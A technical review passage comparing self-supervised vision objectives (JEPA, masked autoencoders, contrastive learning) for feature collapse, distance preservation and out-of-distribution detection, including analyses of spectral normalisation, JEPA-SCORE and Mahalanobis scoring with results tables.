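The objectives also learn properties in a different order. The autoencoder's order depends almost entirely on $\lambda$, while the JEPA also learns properties with a high $\rho$ sooner. For example, a two-layer JEPA whose weights start at 0.01 takes about a fifth longer to learn a property with $\rho = 0.5$ than one with the same $\lambda$ and $\rho = 1$, and the gap widens with depth. In a simulation by Littwin and colleagues, the properties with the highest covariance $\lambda$ had the lowest regression coefficients $\rho$. The autoencoder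 learned these properties first, and the JEPA learned them last. If training stopped early, the two encoders could have almost no properties in common.

A property with a small weight can still be prominent in the features if it varies a lot in the input. In the earlier example, a five-layer JEPA gives the strong nuisance a weight of 0.19 and the signal a weight of 0.62. Their variances in the features, $w^2(g+s)$, are 1.21 and 0.42, so the nuisance still has almost three times the variance of the signal, compared with 21 times in the autoencoder. It would take eight layers for the signal to dominate. Objectives that equalise the variances do not have this problem.

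An encoder can also be too deep. With 30 layers, a property with $\rho = 0.9$ ends up with 34 times the weight of one with $\rho = 0.8$, even though both are fairly reliable. Littwin and colleagues note that a very deep encoder approaches a single dominant direction, which is effectively dimensional collapse. Their equations assume independent properties and specially chosen starting weights. They also leave out the connections that let signals skip layers, and these connections may make a real transformer's effective depth much smaller than its number of layers.

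### Masked autoencoders also lose dimensions

Reconstruction rules out complete collapse, but it still allows substantial partial collapse, as joint embedding does. Zhang and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder on ImageNet-100 and found that the effective rank of its features fell steadily during training.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a masked autoencoder implicitly aligns features. When two images have different visible parts but the same hidden parts, the decoder has to produce the same output for both, and the easiest way is for the encoder to give both visible parts similar features. They prove that if some encoder and decoder could copy images almost perfectly, the reconstruction loss is at least half of an alignment loss over such pairs, plus a constant. The loss has no term that pushes the features of other pairs apart.

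Taken literally, the theorem applies to very few photographs, because two photographs almost never have identical hidden patches. It seems more plausible as an account of approximate matches, such as two cars photographed from the same side. We would also expect the rank to fall if the encoder gradually concentrated on the few properties that best predict hidden patches, so the falling rank does not confirm this explanation in particular.

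As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed U-MAE, which adds a term that penalises the squared similarity between the features of different images. They tested it with linear probes and with fine-tuning, which trains the whole encoder further on labelled images.

| Data and network | Linear probe, MAE | Linear probe, U-MAE | Fine-tuned, MAE | Fine-tuned, U-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ViT-B | 61.2% | 67.5% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
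| ImageNet-100, ViT-L | 64.4% | 72.8% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 55.4% | 58.5% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-L | 62.2% | 65.8% | 83.3% | 83.2% |

The extra penalty term raised the effective rank and made the features much easier for a linear probe to use, but it made no real difference after fine-tuning. The ordinary autoencoder may already have kept most of the information, in directions with too little variance for the probe to use well. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because fine-tuning can also create new features. A distance-based detector uses the features without fine-tuning, so it might benefit from variance being spread more evenly across directions. However, making the penalty ten times stronger lowered the probe's accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 45.1%.

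### Rebuilding images from frozen features

One way to test whether joint embedding discards most of the detail in an image is to try rebuilding the image from its features. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this with several pretrained encoders in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a large decoder to turn its features back into pixels. They compared the results with those of SD-VAE, an autoencoder trained specifically to compress and rebuild images for image generators.

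They judged the results by rFID, which uses a separate image network to compare the overall statistics of the rebuilt images with those of the originals. A lower score means a closer match.

| Encoder | Pretraining | rFID | Linear probe on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | Rebuilding masked images | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-B | Joint embedding | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | Matching images with text | 0.53 | 79.1% |
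| SD-VAE | Compressing and rebuilding images | 0.62 | 8.0% |

The masked autoencoder had the best rFID and DINOv2 had the best probe result, as the contrast between the two families would suggest. But DINOv2 also reconstructed images better than SD-VAE, even though its pretraining didn't require it to reproduce pixels. A smaller version of DINOv2 did almost as well, with an rFID of 0.52.

DINOv2 represents an image with 48 times as many numbers as SD-VAE. It outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each of 256 patches, or 196,608 in total, which is as many as a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains. SD-VAE compresses the same image to 4,096. In the linear theory, an encoder with as many outputs as inputs doesn't need to drop any direction, however low its score. But detectors often use a single vector for the whole image, and averaging the 256 patch vectors to get one can remove details that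 the separate vectors keep.

A good rFID also doesn't prove that the reconstructed details are correct. The decoder was trained partly on an adversarial loss, which rewards images that look real, so it could have learned to fill in plausible detail that the features lack. Because rFID compares two collections of images, a decoder that gave every dog realistic but wrong fur could still score well. PSNR and SSIM would penalise such errors because they compare each image with its original. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) uses both alongside rFID for images rebuilt from DINOv3 features.

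How much detail can be decoded also depends on the layer. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that combining the last several layers of a frozen encoder gives better reconstructions than using only the last one, which is the usual approach. The earlier layers must therefore hold detail that the last layer has lost or made harder to decode. Similarly, the spotlight's colour was easiest to predict from an earlier block of the SimCLR encoder.

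These results weaken the claim that joint embedding removes everything the augmentation changes, at least from the encoder's patch vectors. They do not show that the surviving details affect distances between features, because a decoder, like a probe, can amplify a direction with little variance.

### What each objective hides from a detector

Van Assel and colleagues recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant properties are weak, and joint embedding when those properties are strong or when the designer knows which augmentations to use. This advice is sensible for classification, but a detector may need properties that a classifier should ignore.

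In the earlier example, suppose a broken camera produces an image whose brightness is 10 standard deviations from the average, and the encoder can keep only one number, either signal or brightness. Joint embedding drops the brightness, so the image looks ordinary in feature space. Reconstruction keeps the brightness and places the image far from the training data. If the faint camera pattern is extreme instead, the image stands out with joint embedding but not with reconstruction. An extreme value therefore goes unnoticed with reconstruction when the property is small in the training data, and with joint embedding when the augmentation disturbs the property.

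Comparing an autoencoder's reconstruction with the input gives a second way to detect what the features leave out. If a linear autoencoder drops the camera pattern, the pattern appears in the reconstruction error. It normally adds about 0.04 to the squared error, but it adds 4 when its value is 10 standard deviations from the mean. The error of a nonlinear autoencoder is less predictable, since the model may reconstruct some unfamiliar images accurately or some ordinary ones badly. A joint-embedding encoder has no decoder, so there is no reconstruction to compare with the input.

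A detector could also use the features of both kinds of encoder. Together they would cover the bright image and the unusual camera pattern, but not a property that is both weak and unstable. With $g = 0.04$ and $s = 0.04$, for instance, the reconstruction score is 0.14 and the joint-embedding score is 0.5, both well below the signal's scores.

The hardest case is a property that never varied in training. Its $g$ is zero, so if the augmentation changes it, both scores are zero and neither objective rewards the encoder for keeping it. Whether a new value changes the features then depends on the architecture, the starting weights and what the encoder learned from other properties.

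## Does a full-rank embedding preserve distances between inputs?

Full rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for an embedding to preserve distances between inputs. In the earlier examples, an isotropic embedding of shape gave the same vector to inputs that differed only in colour, while copying a single number into two coordinates multiplied every distance by $\sqrt2$. Rescaling can remove such a factor, even when the collapse is severe. If an encoder writes a number $x$ as $x/\sqrt{128}$ in each of 128 coordinates, the embeddings have rank 1, but the distance between the embeddings of $x$ and $y$ is exactly $|x-y|$.

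Comparing the rank with the number of factors in the data is more informative than comparing it with the number of output dimensions. If a linear encoder receives inputs that vary in three directions and its embeddings vary in only two, the encoder has lost one direction. For a nonlinear encoder, even this comparison can mislead. The map $x \mapsto (\cos x, \sin x)$ wraps a line around a circle. The embeddings have rank 2 and the data has only one factor, but $x$ and $x+2\pi$ get the same embedding.

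We also cannot tell from any rank computed on the training data whether the encoder keeps a factor that was constant in that data, as the earlier pair of encoders showed. Preserving distances therefore requires a condition on the encoder itself.

### Spectral normalisation and its limits

One such condition is the bi-Lipschitz condition, and van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to impose it. A penalty on the network's gradients is easy to add but only encourages the condition. A reversible network, which never reduces the number of dimensions, can guarantee it but needs much more memory. They choose the third way, combining residual blocks with *spectral normalisation*.

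Spectral normalisation limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix $W$, which is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. At every training step, Liu and colleagues estimate this value, $\hat\lambda$, and rescale the matrix if it exceeds a limit $c$:

$$W \;\leftarrow\; \frac{c}{\hat\lambda}\,W \qquad\text{if } \hat\lambda > c$$

If $W$ has singular values 4 and 0.5 and the limit on the largest is 0.9, spectral normalisation rescales them to 0.9 and 0.11, so the direction that $W$ already shrank shrinks further. Spectral normalisation alone therefore does not stop features from collapsing. The residual connection protects against collapse because it adds $g(x)$ to $x$, and $g(x)$ changes less than $x$ does, so it cannot cancel the change in $x$.

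Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, point out that networks in practice break both conditions behind this guarantee. The limit must be below 1, but researchers usually set it between 3 and 6 because this works better. Even a limit of 1 allows $g(x)=-x$, which makes the block output zero for every input. Batch normalisation layers can also stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and his co-authors found stretch factors of up to about 12 in trained networks, so they normalise those layers too.

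The second condition is that the features have as many dimensions as the input. Smith and colleagues prove that no map to a lower-dimensional space is bi-Lipschitz. Their proof uses topology, but derivatives also explain the result. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and one network that van Amersfoort's group used turns it into 640 features. Every image therefore has at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small step has almost no effect on the features. One can move far from the original image by taking many such steps while the features barely change.

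The theorem covers all possible pixel arrays, most of which look like random noise. Photographs probably occupy a much smaller set, and an encoder could preserve distances within it. This would help with unfamiliar photographs, but perhaps not with the output of a broken camera, which may lie outside the set.

### What residual networks do preserve

Smith and colleagues analyse spatial frequencies to explain why spectral normalisation often works anyway. Gradual changes across an image, such as shading, have low frequencies, and fine texture has high ones. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps in steps equivalent to keeping every second pixel. This turns a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 into a row of zeros, just like a plain black row. If a *low-pass filter* removes the high frequencies first, the stripes become plain grey instead of black. Either way, the fine pattern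 disappears unless an earlier layer has copied it into another channel in a coarser form.

Low frequencies survive this reduction, and Smith and colleagues prove that residual blocks can preserve them too. Let $H$ be a low-pass filter that removes the frequencies too high for the final feature map. For inputs $x$ and $y$ to a block $f$, there is a constant $L>0$ such that

$$L\,\|H(x)-H(y)\| \;\le\; \|H(f(x))-H(f(y))\|$$

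This requires $g$ to contract distances and $x-y$ to lie mainly in the low frequencies. The proof relies on ReLU setting negative values to zero. Setting some pixels to zero spreads a low-frequency difference over other frequencies, which weakens its low-frequency part. As a result, $g(x)$ and $g(y)$ differ too little at low frequencies to cancel $x-y$.

In a test on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the differences met the low-frequency condition for 86% of the images but for only 18% to 54% of the feature maps inside the network. Even so, the contraction that the proof requires occurred in every case checked when the limit $c$ was below 1. With higher limits or no normalisation, it occurred at least 85% of the time in every block. The contraction therefore seems to occur more widely than the proof guarantees, but normalisation made little difference on these images. The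 test also used ordinary images, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

A search found images that were far apart but had nearly the same features, even when it changed only low frequencies. Adding low-pass filters after every block prevented this for low-frequency changes but greatly reduced accuracy. A detector built on a network with these filters would also probably miss defects that appear only in fine detail.

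Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, object to all Lipschitz constraints. They argue that a small upper constant concentrates features around their mean and so makes collapse worse. But concentration doesn't necessarily make collapse worse, since dividing every feature by ten also concentrates them and leaves all relative distances unchanged.

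The paper's alternative compares each feature vector with a set of learned reference vectors, using the cosine of the angle between them. It has the advantage of working without residual layers. However, the paper calls the result distance-preserving after proving only an upper bound on distances between outputs, which a constant function also satisfies. The cosine also ignores length, so it cannot distinguish two inputs whose feature vectors differ only in length.

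### Pixel distance and augmentation

Spectral normalisation controls Euclidean distance between arrays of numbers, which can be a poor guide to how different two images are. If an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches between black and white. A plain mid-grey image is only half as far from the original as the shifted image is, although it has no stripes.

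Training on augmented views pushes the encoder to give shifted copies of an image nearly equal embeddings, and the closer these embeddings are, the weaker the lower Lipschitz bound becomes. Suppose two views of a photograph are 30 units apart in pixel space and their embeddings are 0.1 apart. The lower constant $L_1$ can then be at most $0.1/30$, or about 0.003. For an unfamiliar image 30 units from every training image, the bound guarantees only that its embedding is at least 0.1 from theirs, which is no more than the distance between the two views.

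Preserving only low frequencies does not resolve the conflict. A change in the colour of the whole image has the lowest possible frequency, so it is among the differences that residual blocks preserve best, but SimCLR's augmentation trains the network to ignore it.

Distance awareness therefore requires, by definition, a *semantic distance* that reflects meaningful differences. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based OOD Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) similarly argues that estimates of how probable an image is work well on features that group images by meaning. Images otherwise tend to cluster by colour, luminance and texture, which makes changes in meaning hard to detect.

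When the factors behind the data are known, the distance between their values is a natural measure of semantic distance. An encoder that recovers the factors up to a rotation, as in the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, preserves this distance exactly. For photographs, whose factors are unknown, augmentation partly defines semantic distance by specifying which differences to ignore, but it does not specify how much each remaining difference should count.

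### JEPA-SCORE

Another way to detect unusual inputs is to measure how strongly the encoder stretches the space around them. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* that this stretching indicates how common an input is in the training data. They call their measure JEPA-SCORE.

It follows from the change-of-variables formula. If an invertible function $f$ of one variable maps inputs with density $p$ to embeddings, the density of the embeddings is

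$$p_f(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Stretching an interval spreads the same inputs over a greater length, which lowers their density. For the embeddings to have equal density everywhere, $|f'(x)|$ must be proportional to $p(x)$, so the encoder has to stretch regions where inputs are common and contract regions where they are rare.

With many variables, the Jacobian $J(x)$ takes the place of $f'(x)$. It is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ are the stretch factors in perpendicular directions, and their product is the change in volume. JEPA-SCORE is the logarithm of this product:

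$$S(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k(J(x))$$

A higher score means that the input is more common. Calculating the score requires neither labels nor stored training inputs. The score also depends on collapse near the input. The published code replaces singular values below one millionth with one millionth, so a direction in which the encoder does not respond contributes about $-13.8$ to the score.

The argument requires embeddings of equal density, whereas a Gaussian is denser near its centre. Balestriero and his co-authors rely on the similarity, noted earlier, between a high-dimensional Gaussian and an even spread over a sphere. The lengths are indeed nearly equal, but the density still varies a lot. In 256 dimensions, the logarithm of a standard Gaussian's density has a standard deviation of about 11. For an invertible encoder with Gaussian embeddings, the full formula is

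$$\log p(x) = S(x) - \tfrac12\|f(x)\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

and JEPA-SCORE leaves out the term with the length. If the data are already standard normal and the encoder leaves them unchanged, every input has a score of 0, even though some are far rarer than others.

The omission may matter less in trained networks. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) compared the two terms of the density in Glow, an invertible image generator. Ranking CIFAR-10 images by the Jacobian term gave almost the same order as ranking them by the full density, with a rank correlation of 0.998. For the other term, the correlation was 0.588. However, Glow is not a JEPA, and it is trained to maximise the full density directly.

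### Inputs that share an embedding

Real encoders are not invertible, so many inputs can share one embedding. The set of these inputs is a *level set*, and the density of an embedding $z$ is an integral over it:

$$p_f(z) = \int_{\{u:\,f(u)=z\}} \frac{p(u)}{\prod_k \sigma_k(J(u))}\,du$$

Requiring equal density everywhere constrains only the total density for each level set, so the encoder can stretch more around one member and less around another without changing that total. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that the score then no longer determines how common each member is.

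In the earlier example with $h(s,c)=s$, the Jacobian is $(1,0)$ for every input. The strange circle with colour 10 therefore has the same score as the ordinary circles, so JEPA-SCORE misses it, just as a distance would.

Scores can also differ within a level set for reasons unrelated to the training data. Suppose an encoder ignores contrast, so that $f(\alpha x)=f(x)$ for every $\alpha>0$. Differentiating gives $J(\alpha x)=J(x)/\alpha$. Halving the contrast therefore doubles every singular value of $J$, and with 256 of them the score rises by $256\log 2\approx 177$, whether low or high contrast was more common in training.

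Balestriero and his co-authors resolve the ambiguity by treating each training input as a randomly augmented view of an original. If the encoder gives all views of an original the same embedding, averaging over those views estimates how common the original is. This holds only if training reaches the optimum. In practice, they use a single view instead of the average. If the encoder has also lost a factor that the views share, this method cannot recover it.

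One test of the score used mixtures of Gaussians, for which the true density is known. The input dimension ranged from 64 to 512 and the number of samples from 512 to 4,096. The correlation between the score and the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. It usually rose with more samples, but in 256 dimensions it was 0.82 with 512 samples and 0.76 with 4,096.

They also computed scores for 5,000 images from each of several datasets, using DINOv2, two versions of I-JEPA, and MetaCLIP, a network that matches images with text. Galaxy images and MNIST digits scored lower than ImageNet photographs, most clearly in the networks with larger pretraining datasets. This is the desired result, but they only compared histograms. They did not run a standard detection benchmark or compare the score with distance in the same features.

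### An even spread contracts sparse regions

An encoder that spreads its training data evenly must contract the regions where the data are sparse, which is where unfamiliar inputs are most likely to lie. This implication for distance-based detectors follows from the same formula Balestriero and his co-authors use, though they do not discuss it.

The normal cumulative distribution function maps a standard normal variable to a uniform one between 0 and 1. The table compares this map with one that leaves the variable unchanged.

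| Map | Distance between 0 and 1 | Distance between 5 and 6 | Score at 0 | Score at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a uniform distribution | 0.34 | 0.0000003 | −0.9 | −18.9 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With 10,000 training inputs, the largest training input is usually about 3.8. Under the uniform map, a new input at 6 is less than 0.0001 from it, closer than training inputs are to one another on average. A distance-based detector would therefore treat the new input as ordinary, while JEPA-SCORE would flag it. If the embedding leaves the variable unchanged, the new input is 2.2 from the nearest training input, so the distance-based detector would flag it and JEPA-SCORE would not.

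A Gaussian target, such as LeJEPA's, allows the second map if the factor is already Gaussian. A uniform target on a high-dimensional sphere almost allows it too, because each coordinate is nearly Gaussian. The extreme contraction in the table is therefore mainly a problem in low dimensions.

But a Gaussian target also contracts space when the data have gaps. Suppose 99% of the inputs lie near 0 and 1% near 100, both with a standard deviation of 1. An increasing map that makes the distribution standard normal must place the two groups next to each other, with the boundary at about 2.33. A new input at 50 is far from both groups, but its embedding lands at this boundary, close to the embeddings of familiar inputs. In higher dimensions the formula fixes only the product of the stretch factors, so an encoder could contract some directions and leave others unchanged. Which directions it contracts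 depends on the architecture and the rest of the loss.

### Later tests of JEPA-SCORE

Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) found a contrast like the one in this derivation in *LeCellModel*. They trained a small JEPA with LeJEPA's Gaussian target on measurements of gene activity in individual blood cells. A small share of the cells had been exposed to a signalling protein, IL-10 or IL-4, but the network did not receive this label. They measured how often an exposed cell looked more unusual than an unexposed one, where 0.5 is chance.

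When 1% of the cells of one type had been exposed to IL-10, JEPA-SCORE reached 0.84, while distance in the same embedding reached 0.27. Exposed cells therefore usually looked more ordinary than the others when scored by distance. Karin and colleagues explain that the rare cells occupied a compact region, which distance-based methods wrongly treat as dense. They suggest this happens because a rare group has little influence on the Gaussian penalty and because a few genes are enough to match its views. These causes are more specific than the general formula, so the result is consistent with the derivation but doesn't fully confirm it.

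Distance to nearby cells did much better when it was measured after principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance in the gene data. The table compares this distance with JEPA-SCORE. CD14 and CD16 label two types of white blood cell.

| Protein and cell type | JEPA-SCORE, 1% exposed | Distance, 1% exposed | JEPA-SCORE, 10% exposed | Distance, 10% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
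| IL-10, CD16 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| IL-10, CD14 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| IL-4, CD14 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| IL-4, CD16 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

JEPA-SCORE had no clear advantage when exposed cells were rarest, but it did better than the alternatives when these cells were more common. Each figure comes from a single run. The score's performance also depended on the training objective, since the same calculation on an autoencoder's encoder gave results near chance. All these cells were in the training data, so the experiment tested whether the score finds rare inputs within that data. Karin and colleagues leave open how it behaves on inputs outside the training data's range.

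Photographs often have no label to show whether a low-scoring image is rare. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, used DINOv2 to find the lowest-scoring images in CIFAR-10. Of these, 60% showed birds and 24% planes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. The images farthest from their neighbours were spread over many more classes. They argue that the score reflects what is rare in the world, which is plausible for stealth aircraft but hard to verify.

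The score may partly measure how simple an image is. Lu and colleagues measured simplicity by how much JPEG compression shrinks each image, and compared it with Jacobian-based density estimates. For I-JEPA on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between estimated density and simplicity was 0.58. DINOv2 showed no clear pattern on these small images, perhaps because they had to be enlarged. On ImageNet photographs of eagles, the correlations for I-JEPA, DINOv2 and a diffusion model were between 0.51 and 0.66.

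This offers another reading of an example from the original paper, in which the highest-scoring bird photographs showed birds in flight and the lowest-scoring showed seated birds. A picture of a bird against the sky is simpler, and may also be more common. Low contrast is one possible cause of the higher scores, because in the contrast calculation an encoder that ignores contrast gives higher scores to fainter images. Lu and colleagues leave the cause open. Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, since MNIST digits are very simple and still had low scores.

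Even a perfect estimate of density would depend on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) explains this problem in searches for unusual particle collisions. If a quantity $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, no value is rarer than another. But the density of $u^2$ is lowest near 1, so if $u^2$ is recorded instead, the same events near 1 count as the most unusual. The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor at each point. Comparing the scores of two encoders trained on different data might therefore work better than using either score alone.

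The score also takes a lot of computation. Karin and colleagues estimate that the Jacobian of a transformer with more than 100 million parameters requires about 2,000 times as much computation per cell as that of their small network. Park and Um needed the score repeatedly while generating images, so they used only about ten of the largest singular values. This makes the calculation practical but leaves out the directions that the encoder contracts most.

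When an unsupervised score fails, the features may still contain the information it missed. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) tested a frozen video JEPA, V-JEPA 2, on finding driving clips that deserved attention. A score based on how badly the network predicted hidden parts of a clip reached an average precision of 0.29, compared with about 0.24 for chance. A classifier trained on the same features with labels reached 0.50.

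## Do self-supervised features detect unfamiliar inputs better than supervised ones?

Self-supervised features are sometimes better than supervised ones at detecting images from a very different source, but usually worse at detecting new classes that resemble the training classes. Both results depend on how the detector turns features into a score, and in several experiments the choice of score mattered more than the training objective.

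### How researchers test a detector

A test needs two sets of images that were not in the training data. The in-distribution set comes from the same source as the training data, and the OOD set comes from a different one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers are a *far* OOD set, and CIFAR-100 is a *near* one because it contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects.

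The detector gives each image a score, which is higher for images that look less familiar. *AUROC* is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution image, so random guessing gives 0.5. *FPR95* is an error rate at a single threshold, and it has two definitions. One is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. The other is the share of in-distribution images it wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images.

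The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for in-distribution images, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for OOD images. The AUROC is then 0.91, but FPR95 is 25% in the first version and 61% in the second.

The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability that a classifier outputs. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's features to the $k$-th nearest training features. The Mahalanobis score also takes into account how much the training features vary in each direction:

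$$M(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages. Without labels, one can treat the whole training set as a single class.

### Why collapse makes the score important

Suppose the features have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another, nearly collapsed direction. A deviation of 0.01 in the collapsed direction adds $0.01^2/0.000001 = 100$ to the Mahalanobis score, while a deviation of 3 in the main direction adds only 9. The same 0.01 deviation would barely change the Euclidean distances that a nearest-neighbour detector uses. When features have partly collapsed, a Mahalanobis detector can therefore catch an unusual input that a nearest-neighbour detector misses.

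In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) report a case where the choice of score made a large difference. They fine-tuned DINOv2 to classify microscope images of kidney tissue, then tested it on digits, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. In the paper's second version, FPR95 was 77.3% with class probabilities, 1.4% with nearest neighbours and 0.2% with the Mahalanobis score. The features contained the information needed to recognise the foreign images, although the class probabilities did not reveal it.

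The Mahalanobis score has limits too. It can amplify a deviation in the collapsed direction only if the unusual input causes one. Yang and colleagues also point out that detectors usually add a small constant to the variances to make $\Sigma$ invertible, which limits the amplification. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) uses a constant of 0.00001, which would reduce the collapsed direction's contribution in the example from 100 to about 9.

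Another problem arises when the network fits its training images more tightly than new ones. If ordinary test images have a standard deviation of 0.005 in the collapsed direction, instead of the 0.001 seen in training, that direction adds 25 to their scores on average. A deviation of 0.01 is then only two standard deviations from the mean. This may be one reason the Mahalanobis score sometimes does badly. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Ray obtained an average AUROC of 0.679 with the Mahalanobis score and 0.897 with nearest neighbours.

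### Contrastive and supervised training on the same images

Researchers began combining contrastive learning with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection around 2020. Winkens and colleagues (2020) pretrained a network contrastively and then fine-tuned it with labels. Tack and colleagues (2020) added an auxiliary task to contrastive learning in CSI, and Sehwag and colleagues (2021) applied the Mahalanobis score to self-supervised features in SSD. MOOD (2023) used masked image modelling instead of contrastive learning.

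Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, compared objectives under matched conditions by training a ResNet-50 on each of five small image datasets in three ways: as an ordinary classifier, with MoCo, which uses no labels, and with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together all images of the same class. They computed two scores from the networks' 128-dimensional outputs: a Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance matrix for each class, and a label-free estimate of the density of training features around the input. The table gives AUROC for some of the pairs.

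| Training set and OOD set | Classifier, density | Classifier, Mahalanobis | MoCo, density | MoCo, Mahalanobis | Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.574 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, handwritten digits | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.462 | 0.988 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.883 | 0.875 | 0.576 | 0.784 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.567 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
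| CIFAR-100, handwritten digits | 0.646 | 0.656 | 0.307 | 0.398 | 0.625 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.569 | 0.614 | 0.746 |

With the density score, the MoCo features were little better than guessing and sometimes worse, but they were often good at far OOD detection with the Mahalanobis score. That score needs class labels, so MoCo's good results are not evidence that a detector can work without labels.

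Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that training without labels can compete with supervised training on far OOD sets but is ineffective on near ones. But comparing the networks under a single score can be misleading. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, MoCo beats the classifier under the Mahalanobis score, but the classifier with the density score does better than either. With each network's better score, MoCo beats the classifier on seven of the study's sixteen dataset pairs. MoCo loses by about 0.10 and 0.12 on the two pairs that combine CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

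These losses occur partly because MoCo separates the classes less. Keshtmand and colleagues measured how much the distribution of each class's features differed from that of the whole dataset, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Summed over the classes of CIFAR-100, the divergence was 97 for MoCo and 1,604 for supervised contrastive learning. When the known classes overlap this much, the features of a similar new class are likely to overlap with theirs too.

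The MoCo results may also understate how much information the network kept, because the detectors used the same 128 numbers as the contrastive loss rather than features from an earlier layer.

### More directions did not always mean better detection

The same study measured how evenly the features used their dimensions. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in the sum of all $D$, the *spectral decay* is the divergence of these shares from equal ones:

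$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\log\frac{1}{D\,p_k}$$

It is 0 for equal shares and about 0.43 for the earlier example with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A lower value means more directions have substantial variance.

MoCo had the lowest spectral decay on all five datasets. Supervised contrastive learning had lower decay than the classifier on four of them, and on those four it also detected unfamiliar inputs better with the Mahalanobis score. Keshtmand and colleagues take this as a sign that many directions of variance matter for detection. But MoCo used the most directions and was the worst of the three at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The objectives also differ in how they arrange the classes, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of directions.

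### When labels help

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, offer a theory of why labels matter more for near OOD inputs. They treat every possible view of the training images as a point in a graph. Without labels, the link between two views $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

$$w(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\,T(x\mid\bar x)\;T(x'\mid\bar x)\,\big]$$

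where $\bar x$ is a random training image and $T(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that augmentation turns $\bar x$ into $x$. Two views therefore have a strong link if they often come from the same image. Labels add links between views of different images in the same class. The features come from the leading eigenvectors of the normalised matrix of weights, and a form of contrastive learning has the same solution.

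Suppose the training data contain two breeds of cat, and the OOD images show a third. Views of the third breed have many links to views of the other two, so their features mix unless labels pull the known breeds into separate groups. Pictures of dogs have few such links, so they are easier to separate even without labels. The theory also predicts that labels help more when the training images have few links to one another without them.

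In experiments on CIFAR-100, labels improved AUROC by 12.3% for near OOD images and by 6.06% for far ones. The theory predicted that labels would help more with near images, although they still helped with far ones. The theory measures how well a linear probe can separate training images from OOD images. The probe learns from examples of both, whereas a detector normally has no OOD examples. The theory therefore describes what information the features contain more directly than how well a distance score would use it.

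### Training on a single domain

Training with labels can also lead a network to discard information that a far OOD detector needs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) examines classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as slides of colon tissue. Every class shares the features that identify an image as a tissue slide, so these features do not help tell the classes apart.

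The paper's theorem divides the input into domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, which it assumes to be independent. It considers representations $z$ that keep everything needed to predict the label $y$ and minimise

$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Encoding $x_d$ increases the first term without improving the prediction of $y$, so the best representation has $I(x_d;z)=0$.

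Ordinary training does not minimise this expression, and the theorem concerns mutual information over the training data. If the domain features never vary in that data, $I(x_d;z)$ is zero for every encoder, even one that copies its input. This value therefore does not determine how an encoder represents an image from another domain, as with the earlier encoders that differed only in how they represented an unseen colour.

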